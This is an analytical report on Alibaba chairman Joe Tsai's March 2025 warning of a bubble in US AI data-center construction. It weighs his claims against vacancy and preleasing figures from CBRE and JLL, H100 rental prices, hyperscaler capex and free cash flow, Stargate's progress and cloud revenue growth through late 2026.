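# Joe Tsai's March 2025 warning of a bubble in US AI data-center building

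## What Tsai said in Hong Kong and how people reacted

Joe Tsai (蔡崇信) is a cofounder and the chairman of Alibaba Group, a Chinese company that is best known for its online marketplaces but also runs a cloud-computing business and develops the Qwen AI models. On 25 March 2025, he said at the second HSBC Global Investment Summit in Hong Kong that investment in American AI data centers was outpacing demand and that he was starting to see a bubble. He was speaking on stage with David Liao, HSBC's co-chief executive for Asia and the Middle East. The three-day summit had some 4,300 registered participants, according to *Speech by Acting CE at HSBC Global Investment Summit* (Chan, 2025).

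Two events in January had pulled opinion about AI spending in opposite directions. On the 21st, SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in US infrastructure for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. That same month DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1, an open model that it claimed could rival American ones. In December, DeepSeek had said that the training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, a fraction of what American developers were paying, and it had used less advanced chips. US stocks then lost about $1 trillion in value, according to Data Center Dynamics (2025). If a good model could be built that cheaply,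 it was unclear why Stargate needed $500 billion.

The large American companies did not slow down. For 2025, Amazon pledged $100 billion, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta $60–65 billion, while Microsoft planned $80 billion for its fiscal year ending in June. Together, the four companies planned to spend at least $315 billion in roughly one year. Babu and Lamba (2025) noted in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* that Alphabet's figure was 29% above what Wall Street had expected.

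### The terms

A data center is a building full of servers that uses so much electricity that the industry measures its size in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). The biggest users are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run very large data centers for cloud or internet services. They build some sites and lease others from developers. Before building, a cautious developer gets an offtake agreement, a customer's binding promise to take the capacity once it is built. Building on spec means starting before any customer has signed.

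The preleasing rate is the share of capacity under construction that customers have already contracted for, so it falls as developers build more on spec. For finished buildings, the relevant measure is the vacancy rate, the share of capacity offered for lease that has no tenant. A fully leased building can still hold idle machines, which lower utilization, the share of installed computing capacity that is doing work.

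Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capex. In a bubble, investment or asset prices depend on expected demand or returns that will not arrive. Unlike capex and free cash flow, a bubble cannot be measured at the time, because whether it is one depends on what happens later.

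### The remarks

Tsai said he was still astounded by the numbers "being thrown around" in the US. People were talking about $500 billion, or several hundred billion, and he did not think that was "entirely necessary". He said they were investing "ahead of the demand that they are seeing today" but "projecting much bigger demand". HSBC's summit page has video highlights of the conversation but no transcript, so these quotations come from news reports. The fullest is Bloomberg's, published by The Edge Malaysia as *Alibaba's Tsai warns of 'bubble' in AI data centre build-out* (2025).

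Some readers never saw the last clause. The Reuters account, *Alibaba says to restart hiring, sees signs of start of AI bubble* (Wu and Li, 2025), ended the quotation at "today", which makes Tsai sound harsher than he was. *Alibaba's chair issues 'bubble' warning about U.S. AI investments* (Meyer, 2025) also left the clause out but kept what followed: "Is that thinking correct or incorrect? You can make a judgement." When the versions are combined, "that thinking" most naturally means the investors' projection of larger demand, which Tsai described but declined to call wrong.

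Tsai was blunter about financing. He said he was worried to see developers building data centers "on spec", and he described funds coming out to raise "billions or millions of capital". Some of these projects, he said, were seeking money without "uptake" agreements, in Bloomberg's wording (the industry term is "offtake"). He was discussing such projects when he said he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble". According to Meyer, he immediately added that this did not "take away from our excitement about AI".

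Tsai was excited about the potential market for AI, which he put at "at least" $10 trillion. 陳韋廷, in a Chinese-language report for the financial site 鉅亨網, gives the arithmetic: world output is about $100 trillion a year, human labor contributes about 60% of it, and AI might do 20% of that work at 20% lower cost, which comes to $9.6 trillion. Compared with a market of that size, $500 billion over four years is a modest outlay. Tsai was hardly predicting that demand for AI would never come, so his worry makes sense as one about timing and about who would be stuck with the buildings in the meantime.

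Reports disagree about where Tsai thought a bubble was forming. Reuters put it in the US. Bloomberg described a rush to build "from the US to Asia", and Bisnow's *Alibaba Head Sees AI Bubble Forming* said he warned of oversupply globally and "specifically" in the United States. On the day of Tsai's remarks, Dolphin Research (2025), an investment-analysis firm, complained that people were taking him out of context and that he had mainly meant the US. It argued that China's AI build-out had barely begun and was short of supply because of the American chip ban. Tsai's quotations partly support both readings, since he named the US when he talked about the sums but named no country when he talked about building on spec. US data are therefore a fair test of his warning on either reading, though a glut in Malaysia or India might also count for the wider one.

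Tsai gave the warning in only one speech, in March 2025. Articles that presented it as news in November 2025 repeated the earlier story, citing the same summit and the same $500 billion figure. At least one turned Meyer's paraphrase of the remark about building on spec into a direct quotation from Tsai. Tsai did speak in Hong Kong that month, at the University of Hong Kong on 5 November. HKU Business School's summary, *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke at Edward K Y Chen Distinguished Lecture* (2025), covers open-source models, China's cheap data-center construction and advice to students, but does not mention a bubble. By February 2026, Tsai was saying that there was no bubble.

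### Four claims and what would test them

Tsai made four claims, any of which could be right even if the others were wrong. He said that the sums under discussion in the US were not all necessary, that investment was running ahead of present demand, that funds were raising money to build data centers without committed customers, and that a bubble was beginning. Teson's *Alibaba's President Warns of an AI Financial Bubble* ran separate claims together by moving directly from Stargate's $500 billion to the lack of contracts with customers. Stargate had a customer from the day it was announced, because it was set up to build for OpenAI. However, an agreement to buy computing capacity gives little assurance that OpenAI would earn enough to pay for the buildings.

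Tsai's word "entirely" limited his claim about the sums to saying that some of the money was surplus. Evidence for this would include companies cutting their plans and still serving all their customers, or large write-offs of chips and buildings that nobody wanted. If companies spent everything they had planned and still had to turn customers away, that would count against him. Cuts made because lenders pulled back would prove little, since the capacity may have been useful but unaffordable. 陳韋廷 adds, apparently from Tsai, that many of the US announcements repeated or overlapped one another. If so, the real total was smaller than the headlines suggested, and so was any excess.

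Tsai's claim that investment ran ahead of *present* demand was close to a truism, since a developer who waits for demand before building will always be late. Stargate's first complex, in Abilene, Texas, would not be complete until mid-2026, according to Tangermann's *Alibaba Head Warns AI Industry Is Showing Signs of Bubble*. The claim becomes worth testing if read as a forecast that demand would still fall short when the capacity opened. Rising vacancy, idle chips and falling rents would support that forecast, while full buildings with busy machines would refute it.

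Building on spec is the easiest of the four to check, because the preleasing rate measures it almost directly. A low or falling rate would be evidence for Tsai's view, and a high one would be evidence against it. But he spoke of "a number of people", which could describe a few small funds even if the large developers had tenants for everything. In that case, the rate could be high and his observation would still be true, but much less important. The rate also treats all tenants alike, though a commitment from a startup that depends on investors' money is less reliable than one from Microsoft.

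It is much harder to tell whether there is a bubble. Direct evidence would come from comparing years of revenue from AI services with the capital spending that made them possible. For a quicker indication, Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management looks for four conditions, which Fortune (2026) lists as extreme overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, a surge in the issue of new shares, and a flood of new participants. These conditions describe stock markets, whereas Tsai was talking about buildings, although the funds he described as "coming out" to raise capital resemble Lamont's new participants. Neither a crash in technology shares nor a continuing boom would by itself settle whether Tsai was right, since prices can fall while data centers stay full, and a bubble that is only beginning may inflate for years.

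Tsai made his forecast even harder to judge by not saying when the trouble should show, how much of the several hundred billion dollars was excess, or what level of vacancy or speculative building would justify alarm rather than worry. Anyone judging the bubble claim therefore has to choose their own thresholds.

### The reaction

Alibaba's shares fell more than 3% in Hong Kong that day. Tangermann wrote that they slid "in response to the news", but none of the reports shows that Tsai's remark caused the fall. Tsai had also announced that Alibaba would start hiring again after 12 quarters of falling headcount. Hong Kong's main technology index had already risen 24% since the start of the year, which alone could have led some investors to sell.

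It is also hard to tell from American share prices how investors reacted to Tsai's warning. Vertiv, which makes data-center equipment, fell sharply on 26 March and lost 24.1% over the month. finanzen.at's *Why Shares in Nvidia Partner Vertiv Dipped in March* (2025) blamed tariffs, new US export restrictions on 80 organizations, and analysts' lower expectations for equipment orders. Microsoft fell more than 1% on the same day, when the brokerage TD Cowen published a pessimistic note about Microsoft's leases. In Australia, Market Index's *NextDC, Goodman and DigiCo slide as Microsoft scraps data centre plans* (2025) linked falls in three data-center stocks to both that note and Tsai's warning. Because the two pieces of news came a day apart, their effects on share prices cannot be separated.

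The American investor Gene Munster answered Tsai on X. According to Teson, he pointed out that US technology companies had just raised their forecasts for 2025 spending growth from 20% to more than 40%. He thought the difference in tone might reflect conditions in China and the West, and he expected an AI bull market to last at least two more years. The spending forecasts are a weak rebuttal, since Tsai's complaint was that Americans were spending too much. Munster's prediction about the bull market is firmer than anything Tsai offered, though.

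Meyer suspected "a hint of a taunt" in Tsai's warning. Chinese developers were concentrating on small, open models, and the day before, Alibaba had released a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen that could run on a powerful desktop computer. Whether or not he was right, Tsai had an interest in calling Stargate overkill because he had such products to promote, and critics could reply that Alibaba had itself just promised at least 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure.

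Others had worried before Tsai. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, had been asking since 2024 what problem all the new capacity was meant to solve. In late January 2025 Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, told the Financial Times that the US market was "very similar" to that of 1998 and 1999, just before the dotcom crash. He said that a major technology would change the world and succeed, but that "some people are confusing that with the investments being successful". He added that high valuations together with interest-rate risk could "prick the bubble" (*Wall St's AI bubble resembles run-up to dotcom crash*, 2025).

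Dalio was talking about share prices and Tsai about construction, but in both arguments enthusiasm for the technology is compatible with alarm about the money. Dalio's version has the advantage of implying a timeline. The dotcom peak came in March 2000, between three months and a little over two years after the period he named, which would put the equivalent peak somewhere between spring 2025 and early 2027. He did not hold himself to that timeline, and a year later he said AI was in "the early stages of a bubble" (Bove, 2026, *Ray Dalio says AI is in 'the early stages of a bubble'*).

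The closest thing to hard evidence that spring came from TD Cowen. On 21 February its analysts wrote, based on inquiries among suppliers, that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts", let agreements for more than a gigawatt at larger sites expire, and walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that the analysts first saw this as a possible "oversupply position", but stressed that this was only their interpretation. By the following Monday they had shifted the emphasis to OpenAI, which was moving work from Microsoft to partners such as Oracle, and called the overall effect "net neutral for third-party data center demand". Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities saw nothing unusual. In a note quoted in IT Brew's *Microsoft disinvestment in AI data centers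 has some in tech industry wondering* (2025), he wrote that a company spending $80 billion a year moves in and out of leases, and that many of these had never "officially" been signed.

The day after Tsai's speech, TD Cowen raised its estimate of the projects Microsoft had abandoned in the US and Europe over six months to 2 gigawatts. The analysts said Microsoft had pulled back because it had more capacity coming than its current demand forecast required, and they traced most of the retreat to its decision not to support further training of OpenAI's models. They also found that Google was taking over the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta was doing so in the US, as Babu and Lamba reported. This greatly weakens the case for a general glut, though headlines about the 2 gigawatts tended to obscure it.

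Microsoft said much the same thing from month to month: it might "strategically pace or adjust" its building in some areas, but it would grow in all regions, and its $80 billion plan was on track. In April it confirmed a pause at its sites in Licking County, Ohio. Fortune (2025) reported the same assurance, along with the company's statement that it had doubled its data-center capacity in three years. Microsoft had overshot its own forecast, but two other hyperscalers wanted what it gave up, so the episode is poor evidence for a surplus of buildings in early 2025. It is less informative about demand for AI itself, because Google and Meta were also building ahead of customer demand, and a lease does not show whether anyone is using the machines.

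## Whether the new data centers have found users

A signed lease shows that someone has promised to pay for a data center, but it doesn't show that anyone needs it. The preleasing rate applies during construction, the vacancy rate once the building is finished, and utilization once a tenant has moved in.

Preleasing, vacancy and utilization rates can all mislead. Suppose an AI startup leases an entire data center two years before it opens. The preleasing rate is 100%, and the vacancy rate is zero on opening day. If the startup then runs only half its chips, utilization is 50%, but the other two rates don't change. If the startup goes bankrupt, the landlord has an empty building, much as if he had built it without a tenant lined up. The preleasing rate also covers only projects under construction, so it leaves out a fund that raised money, found no customer and gave up before breaking ground.

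### Empty space

Most of the public figures come from CBRE and JLL, two commercial property firms that find tenants for data centers and arrange loans for their owners. Both firms benefit when people believe that space is scarce, which is a good reason to discount their forecasts. Their counts of empty space are more credible, because the two firms are rivals that use different methods and both have found very little of it.

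CBRE tracks the space that landlords lease wholesale in eight "primary" markets, from Northern Virginia to Hillsboro, Oregon. A month before Tsai spoke, CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2024* (2025) reported a record-low vacancy rate of 1.9% on 6.9 gigawatts of capacity. Vacancy had fallen to 1.6% by mid-2025, according to *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* (2025), and CBRE reported 1.4% at the end of that year. The rate was again 1.4% in mid-2026, when capacity had reached 10.9 gigawatts (CBRE, 2026).

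The 1.4% vacancy rate amounts to about 150 of 10,903 megawatts. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) lists 148 empty megawatts across eight markets, including 39.6 in Dallas, 29.5 in Atlanta and only 10.8 in Northern Virginia, the largest of the eight. At the end of 2024, the total was about 132 megawatts. Landlords added nearly 4,000 megawatts over the next eighteen months, but empty capacity rose by only about 16. CBRE revised some of its inventory figures during that period, but no plausible revision would show a glut.

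The preleasing rate in these markets also rose, from 74.3% in mid-2025 to 80.4% a year later, which is evidence against Tsai's warning. But the amount of capacity being built without a customer grew slightly, because developers were building more overall. GlobeSt's *US data center capacity reaches record levels but more still needed* (2025) reported 5,242.5 megawatts under construction in mid-2025. About 1,350 of those had no customer. By mid-2026, developers had 7,481 megawatts under construction, about 1,470 of them without a customer. CBRE put the uncommitted space at about six months of demand, which is hardly alarming.

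### Why JLL's numbers are so much larger

*Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) gives JLL's figures for the first half of 2026 as 1% vacancy, 66 gigawatts under construction and 25 gigawatts of "absorption", the industry's word for take-up. CBRE puts net absorption over the same six months at 1.46 gigawatts, about a seventeenth as much.

The two firms count different things. CBRE takes the space that tenants newly occupied in its eight markets and subtracts the space they left. JLL includes data centers that hyperscalers own and covers all of North America, including "frontier" areas such as West Texas, where developers are building 77% of the new capacity. Its absorption evidently includes space that nobody can enter yet. In mid-2025, JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025) attributed virtually all absorption to preleasing because so little space was vacant. The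 25 gigawatts can hardly be anything but preleasing, since North America had 39 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2025 and developers had finished only 9 of those during the year. Most tenants signing now are contracting for delivery in 2028, so JLL's figure measures leasing commitments.

JLL also changed how it measures vacancy partway through the period. Its *North America Data Center Report Year-end 2024* gave a vacancy rate of 2.6% for colocation, meaning data centers whose owners lease space to others, and by mid-2025 the rate was 2.3%. Batson (2026), in *North America Data Center Report*, then included the hyperscalers' own buildings, which are never offered for lease and so count as full, and reported 1% vacancy for the end of 2025. He also recalculated the 2024 rate with the new method and got 1%, so the apparent drop from 2.3% comes mostly from the change in method.

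| Firm and date | Capacity standing | Vacancy rate | Under construction | Committed before completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRE, end of 2024 | 6.9 GW | 1.9% | 6.4 GW | – |
| CBRE, mid-2025 | 8.2 GW | 1.6% | 5.2 GW | 74.3% |
| CBRE, end of 2025 | 9.4 GW | 1.4% | 6.0 GW | – |
| CBRE, mid-2026 | 10.9 GW | 1.4% | 7.5 GW | 80.4% |
| JLL, end of 2024, colocation only | – | 2.6% | 6.5 GW | 72% |
| JLL, mid-2025, colocation only | 15.5 GW | 2.3% | 7.8 GW | 73% |
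| Batson for JLL, end of 2025, with hyperscalers' own | 39 GW | 1% | 35 GW | 92% |
| Steele for JLL, mid-2026, with hyperscalers' own | – | 1% | 66 GW | 95% |

Batson thinks that fears of a bubble are "difficult to reconcile with 99% sector occupancy". His argument is weaker than it sounds, because about half of the occupied space is in buildings that hyperscalers own and use themselves. If all the empty space is in the half that landlords lease out, vacancy there is about 2%, close to where it stood before the change. That is still very low, and lower than is typical for offices.

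### What a commitment is worth

JLL's 95% for mid-2026 needs the same correction. Hyperscalers are building 28 of the 66 gigawatts under construction for themselves, and JLL counts all 28 as committed. Of the remaining 38, about 35 have tenants, a preleasing rate of roughly 91%. A similar calculation for the end of 2025 gives about 87%. Tsai's description of developers building without customers therefore fits only a small and shrinking part of the market.

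Tsai was right, however, that some construction was speculative. In mid-2025 JLL reported that lenders were making a few speculative construction loans in the main markets, but not many because so much space already had tenants. Most of these loans went to owners who were converting industrial property and had already secured power. By contrast, a developer who had already signed long leases with tenants could borrow up to 85% of a project's cost.

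The high rates are much weaker evidence on Tsai's other complaint, that Americans were investing ahead of present demand. A hyperscaler that builds for itself without knowing which customers will fill the building is doing what he described, yet the statistics count the building as fully committed. A hyperscaler that signs a lease for 2028 takes the same risk in a landlord's building. Mark Muro, who studies the digital economy at the Brookings Institution, made a similar point about CBRE's 2025 figures. According to WCBM's *Data center market coming off record year amid demand from AI, more*, he thought companies were taking space to meet forecast growth, and he warned that the uptake of AI might be choppy.

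How secure a prelease is also depends on the tenant. By Steele's count, hyperscalers account for 59% of tenant demand in 2026, neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) for 11%, and companies that do nothing but AI for 7%. A 430-megawatt campus in Sullivan County, Indiana, is fully preleased to Fluidstack, a neocloud. Its capacity is nearly three times all the vacant capacity in CBRE's eight markets. CBRE reported that the developer, Meridian Arc, raised $5.7 billion for the campus by selling high-yield bonds, which investors regard as riskier. The project has the kind of offtake agreement that Tsai found missing elsewhere, but the agreement's value depends on Fluidstack's ability to pay for years.

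CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) observed that some landlords were leasing large amounts of space to tenants without an investment-grade credit rating, while others would serve only the biggest technology companies. It said a slowdown would reveal the difference in the landlords' financial health. Batson of JLL estimated that tenants with risky business models would make up less than 10% of future tenancy. JLL earns fees from the deals, so that estimate deserves some suspicion, but even if the share were twice as high, most of the space would go to companies that can pay.

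### Whether the chips are working

There is no good public figure for how much of North America's data-center capacity is in use. Property firms count leases, and the companies that know how busy their own machines are have little reason to publish it. The closest evidence in the property data is CBRE's report that "take or pay" clauses were becoming common. These require tenants to pay for at least 60% to 85% of the power they have reserved, whether they use it or not. Tenants used to pay for the power their servers consumed. There would be no reason to ask for such a clause if tenants always used what they reserved. But the clauses don't show how many tenants use less, and a tenant may be keeping power for machines that have yet to arrive.

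The rent of AI chips is a better guide, because an owner with idle machines has good reason to cut the price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks one-year contracts for the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. The rent fell to a low of $1.70 an hour per chip in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it has an interest in a busy market, but its anecdotes are all consistent with rising demand. When its staff looked for as few as 64 chips, half the providers they asked had sold out completely. Some customers were also renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before.

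The low came seven months after Tsai's speech. Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, the companies that rent out chips had much more stock and competed on price, while demand was only starting to accelerate. On that evidence, Tsai described the market at the time fairly well. The investors "projecting much bigger demand" turned out to be right about the following year.

Rents kept rising in 2026, although the measures disagree about the level. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an index from Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, stood at $3.28 an hour for the H100 on 7 September, up 22% in a month. In mid-October an index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). None of these figures can simply be joined to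 SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts to make a longer series. On 22 November the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily put the rise over the past year at nearly 60%. Nvidia's shares had meanwhile lost almost half their value since October, so judging demand for chips by the share price would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Rents can rise for reasons other than heavier use of the chips. Sing Tao Daily mentioned one view that the increase may reflect tighter credit, presumably because companies that cannot borrow to buy new chips rent old ones instead. SemiAnalysis found that expensive memory had raised the price of servers so much that some operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which kept supply down. It also found that customers were refusing to give up chips they had rented on demand, which adds to the shortage even if those chips sit idle. Still, it seems unlikely that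 anyone would pay more each season for a four-year-old chip if large numbers of newer ones were idle.

Microsoft's position changed in the same direction. In March 2025 TD Cowen's analysts believed that it had more capacity coming than it needed, and in October 2026 Microsoft said that demand exceeded supply. However, a company that sells computing has an incentive to say this, and construction delays can cause a shortage as easily as strong demand can. The statement is useful evidence mainly because it agrees with the rents.

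### Missing power or missing customers

Low vacancy can reflect plentiful customers or slow construction. In February 2025, Pat Lynch, who runs CBRE's data-center business, called the near-term risk of oversupply "minimal". He said in CBRE's *North American Data Center Construction Hit New Heights in 2024* (2025) that nobody could build fast enough to cause a glut, because power took too long to arrive and the wait for transformers, generators and switchgear was 36 months or more. JLL made the same argument that summer, when the average wait for a grid connection had reached four years. It said this obstacle was "preventing a bubble from forming".

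CBRE's 2025 figures offer a rough test of whether developers were short of customers or of permits and power. Capacity under construction fell from 6,350 megawatts to 5,243 in the first half of the year and had recovered only to 5,994 by the end. A shortage of customers should have raised vacancy and lowered rents, but vacancy fell and asking rents for small blocks rose 6.5% over the year, although that was only about half the increase of 2024. CBRE blamed the delays on permits, zoning and power. Capacity under construction then rose 24.8% in six months, which fits an easing bottleneck much better than a lack of tenants.

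The rebound counts against Lynch's argument, however. At the end of 2025, CBRE expected that the number of data centers under construction would not reach a new high in 2026, but by June the capacity under construction was at a record. If developers can get around the limits on power and permits faster than experts predict, those limits protect less against overbuilding than Lynch and JLL thought.

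Around Atlanta, some speculators had bought land in the hope of securing a power connection. By mid-2025 they were struggling to get one without a hyperscaler's credit behind them, and JLL expected new utility rules and zoning disputes to squeeze them out. Utilities elsewhere were also asking for larger deposits and minimum payments to deter speculators. Such projects can't get power because they have no customer, so they fail before anything is built. These speculators are probably the most similar to the funds that worried Tsai. Vacancy and preleasing rates leave them out, so those rates can't show how many lost their money.

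Signs of weak demand during construction do not always lead to empty space. In mid-2025, JLL reported that preleasing in Hillsboro had slowed even though a lot of capacity was under construction, and that landlords were starting to offer better terms. A year later, CBRE found that 1.1 of the market's 491 megawatts were vacant.

Most of the test of Tsai's warning is still to come, because the 66 gigawatts of data centers under construction in mid-2026 far exceed the total capacity that existed six months earlier. About 3.3 gigawatts of this have no committed user. If all of that opened empty, vacancy across JLL's whole market would rise from 1% to about 3.5%, which landlords could easily withstand. If tenants also backed out of a tenth of the roughly 35 gigawatts they have promised to take, vacancy would be about 7%. Most of the risk is therefore that tenants will be unable to keep paying,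 rather than that buildings will go unlet.

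## Whether the spending is earning a return

Tenants can keep paying for data centers if the machines inside earn enough money, or if investors keep covering the shortfall. Tsai's claims that some of the spending was unnecessary and that a bubble was forming both depend on which is happening.

### What the four companies spent

By the time Tsai spoke, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had pledged $315–320 billion. They spent more than $416 billion in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

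Some of that gap arises because Microsoft's pledge was for its fiscal year, while the $118 billion in the table below is for the calendar year, when its spending was rising quickly. The trade publication Channel Dive reports that Microsoft spent about what it had pledged for the fiscal year. The other three companies pledged $235–240 billion and spent about $298 billion, roughly a quarter more.

| Company | Pledged by March 2025 | Spent in 2025 | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
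|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $100bn | $134.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $75bn | $91.5bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $80bn (fiscal year) | $118bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $60–65bn | $72.2bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $315–320bn | over $416bn | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

Totals also vary with the definition of capex. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives only $359 billion for the same four companies in 2025, using Bloomberg's calculations. Platformonomics includes finance leases, under which a company in effect buys servers in installments. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, found that Microsoft counts such leases as capex, while Alphabet reports only the cash it pays out. Even by the $359 billion figure, the four companies spent at least 12% more than they had pledged.

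The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their October plans for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, more than twice the sums that astounded Tsai. The top of that range had been $745 billion in July, but Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. Fitzgerald, who writes the Platformonomics blog and has reviewed these companies' capex every year for a decade, expects the four to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

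Microsoft came closest to testing whether these companies could cut back without running short of computing capacity. After abandoning gigawatts of leases, it told investors that growth in its capital spending would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, was still saying in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply. This is fairly strong evidence against Tsai's claim about the amounts being spent, at least for companies that sell computing to others.

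Meta is a harder case because, unlike the other three, it has no large cloud business whose customers help pay for its data centers. It spent 44% of its revenue on capex in 2025, the highest share of the four. In October it told investors that Muse, its AI system, was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. It said it would then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". Meta is therefore building for revenue it does not yet have, which is what Tsai meant by "projecting much bigger demand".

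### What has become of Stargate

Stargate, the $500 billion plan that Tsai singled out, is now under construction at several very large sites. Its Abilene campus is the largest project in the $89.5 billion of active data-center construction in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. About an hour away in Shackelford County, Vantage Data Centers is building Stargate Frontier for OpenAI. Work there was well under way by October 2026, and in November the state approved a 2,582-megawatt on-site gas plant, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way*. The first permit, for 709 megawatts, had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

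A third site is under construction in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million H100 chips. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them.

None of these figures shows how much Stargate has spent, so they cannot confirm that the first $100 billion was deployed "immediately". They do show that more than one company would pay the $500 billion, with Vantage paying for buildings and Oracle for chips. Each presumably reports the spending as its own, so adding the $500 billion to Oracle's plans would count some of the same money twice. This supports the suggestion in 陳韋廷's report that many of the announcements overlapped.

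The project was also far from finished. *Stargate* (ServerNews, July 2026), summarizing a report by Datacenter Knowledge, listed serious risks and concluded that the organizers had yet to prove they could build infrastructure on that scale. But with construction this far along and a customer waiting, the project doesn't look like the surplus Tsai suspected. Whether it was worth building depends on OpenAI's ability to pay for it through the 2030s.

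### What the money has brought in

All three big cloud businesses are growing faster than they were when Tsai spoke. Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud unit, rose 39.3% to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest growth in nearly five years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Growth was 24% at the end of 2025, according to Amazon's results. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48%.

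In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*). Revenue had grown 82% in the previous quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). But part of the latest increase came from selling TPU systems, complete machines built with Google's own AI chips, which the company called "a meaningful contributor" (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Unlike monthly payments for rented computing, these sales may not be repeated, so the 103% overstates how fast Google's recurring business is growing.

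The best estimate of a return comes from AWS, because Amazon publishes AWS's revenue and capex. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, AWS's quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion. Its quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Over a full year, those increases would come to about $52 billion of revenue and $26 billion of operating income. AWS's capex in 2025 was $96.5 billion, so each dollar invested that year was followed by about 54 cents of extra annual revenue and 27 cents of extra annual operating income.

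This calculation is crude, because some of the growth came from equipment bought in 2026 and some from ordinary cloud services that have little to do with AI. But even half that return would be respectable, and AWS probably could not have earned it if the capacity added in 2025 were idle.

The spending that followed will need to bring in much more revenue to earn a return. AWS's capex reached $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue for the quarter. In 2025, its capex was about three-quarters of its revenue.

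Among the companies that build AI models, Anthropic has the most striking results. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). That was 45% more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and about twelve times as much as a year earlier. By the end of October its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, and 11,900 customers were each paying more than $100,000 a year (TMTPost, 2026, *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*).

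Anthropic's success is weak evidence about OpenAI's finances. The two compete for the same customers, so a good year for Anthropic could make it harder for OpenAI to pay for Stargate.

### Where the cash went

The cloud businesses are profitable, but their owners are running out of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Most of that fall came in the last quarter, when the twelve-month total dropped from $150.6 billion. Another quarterly drop of that size would make the total negative.

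Amazon's free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion. Its operations generated more cash than ever, $37.6 billion more than in the year before, but its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

Alphabet's free cash flow for the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that cash from operations fell 13% while capex more than doubled to $51.4 billion. A $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion of inventory that Alphabet linked to its TPU sales made the quarter look worse than usual, but free cash flow would have been slightly below zero even without them. Alphabet was buying back its own shares a year earlier. This quarter it bought none, sold $12.4 billion of new ones and borrowed $28.7 billion.

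Alphabet has also promised to spend much more. Its quarterly filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). These cover chips, servers and electricity, along with some things unrelated to AI, such as video rights. Another $130.5 billion is for data-center and energy leases that have not started. Customers have signed contracts for $567.7 billion of future revenue. Those contracts need not cover all of the commitments, because Alphabet can use the same servers for its search engine and YouTube. Even so, Alphabet has committed several hundred billion dollars in anticipation of business that is not yet under contract.

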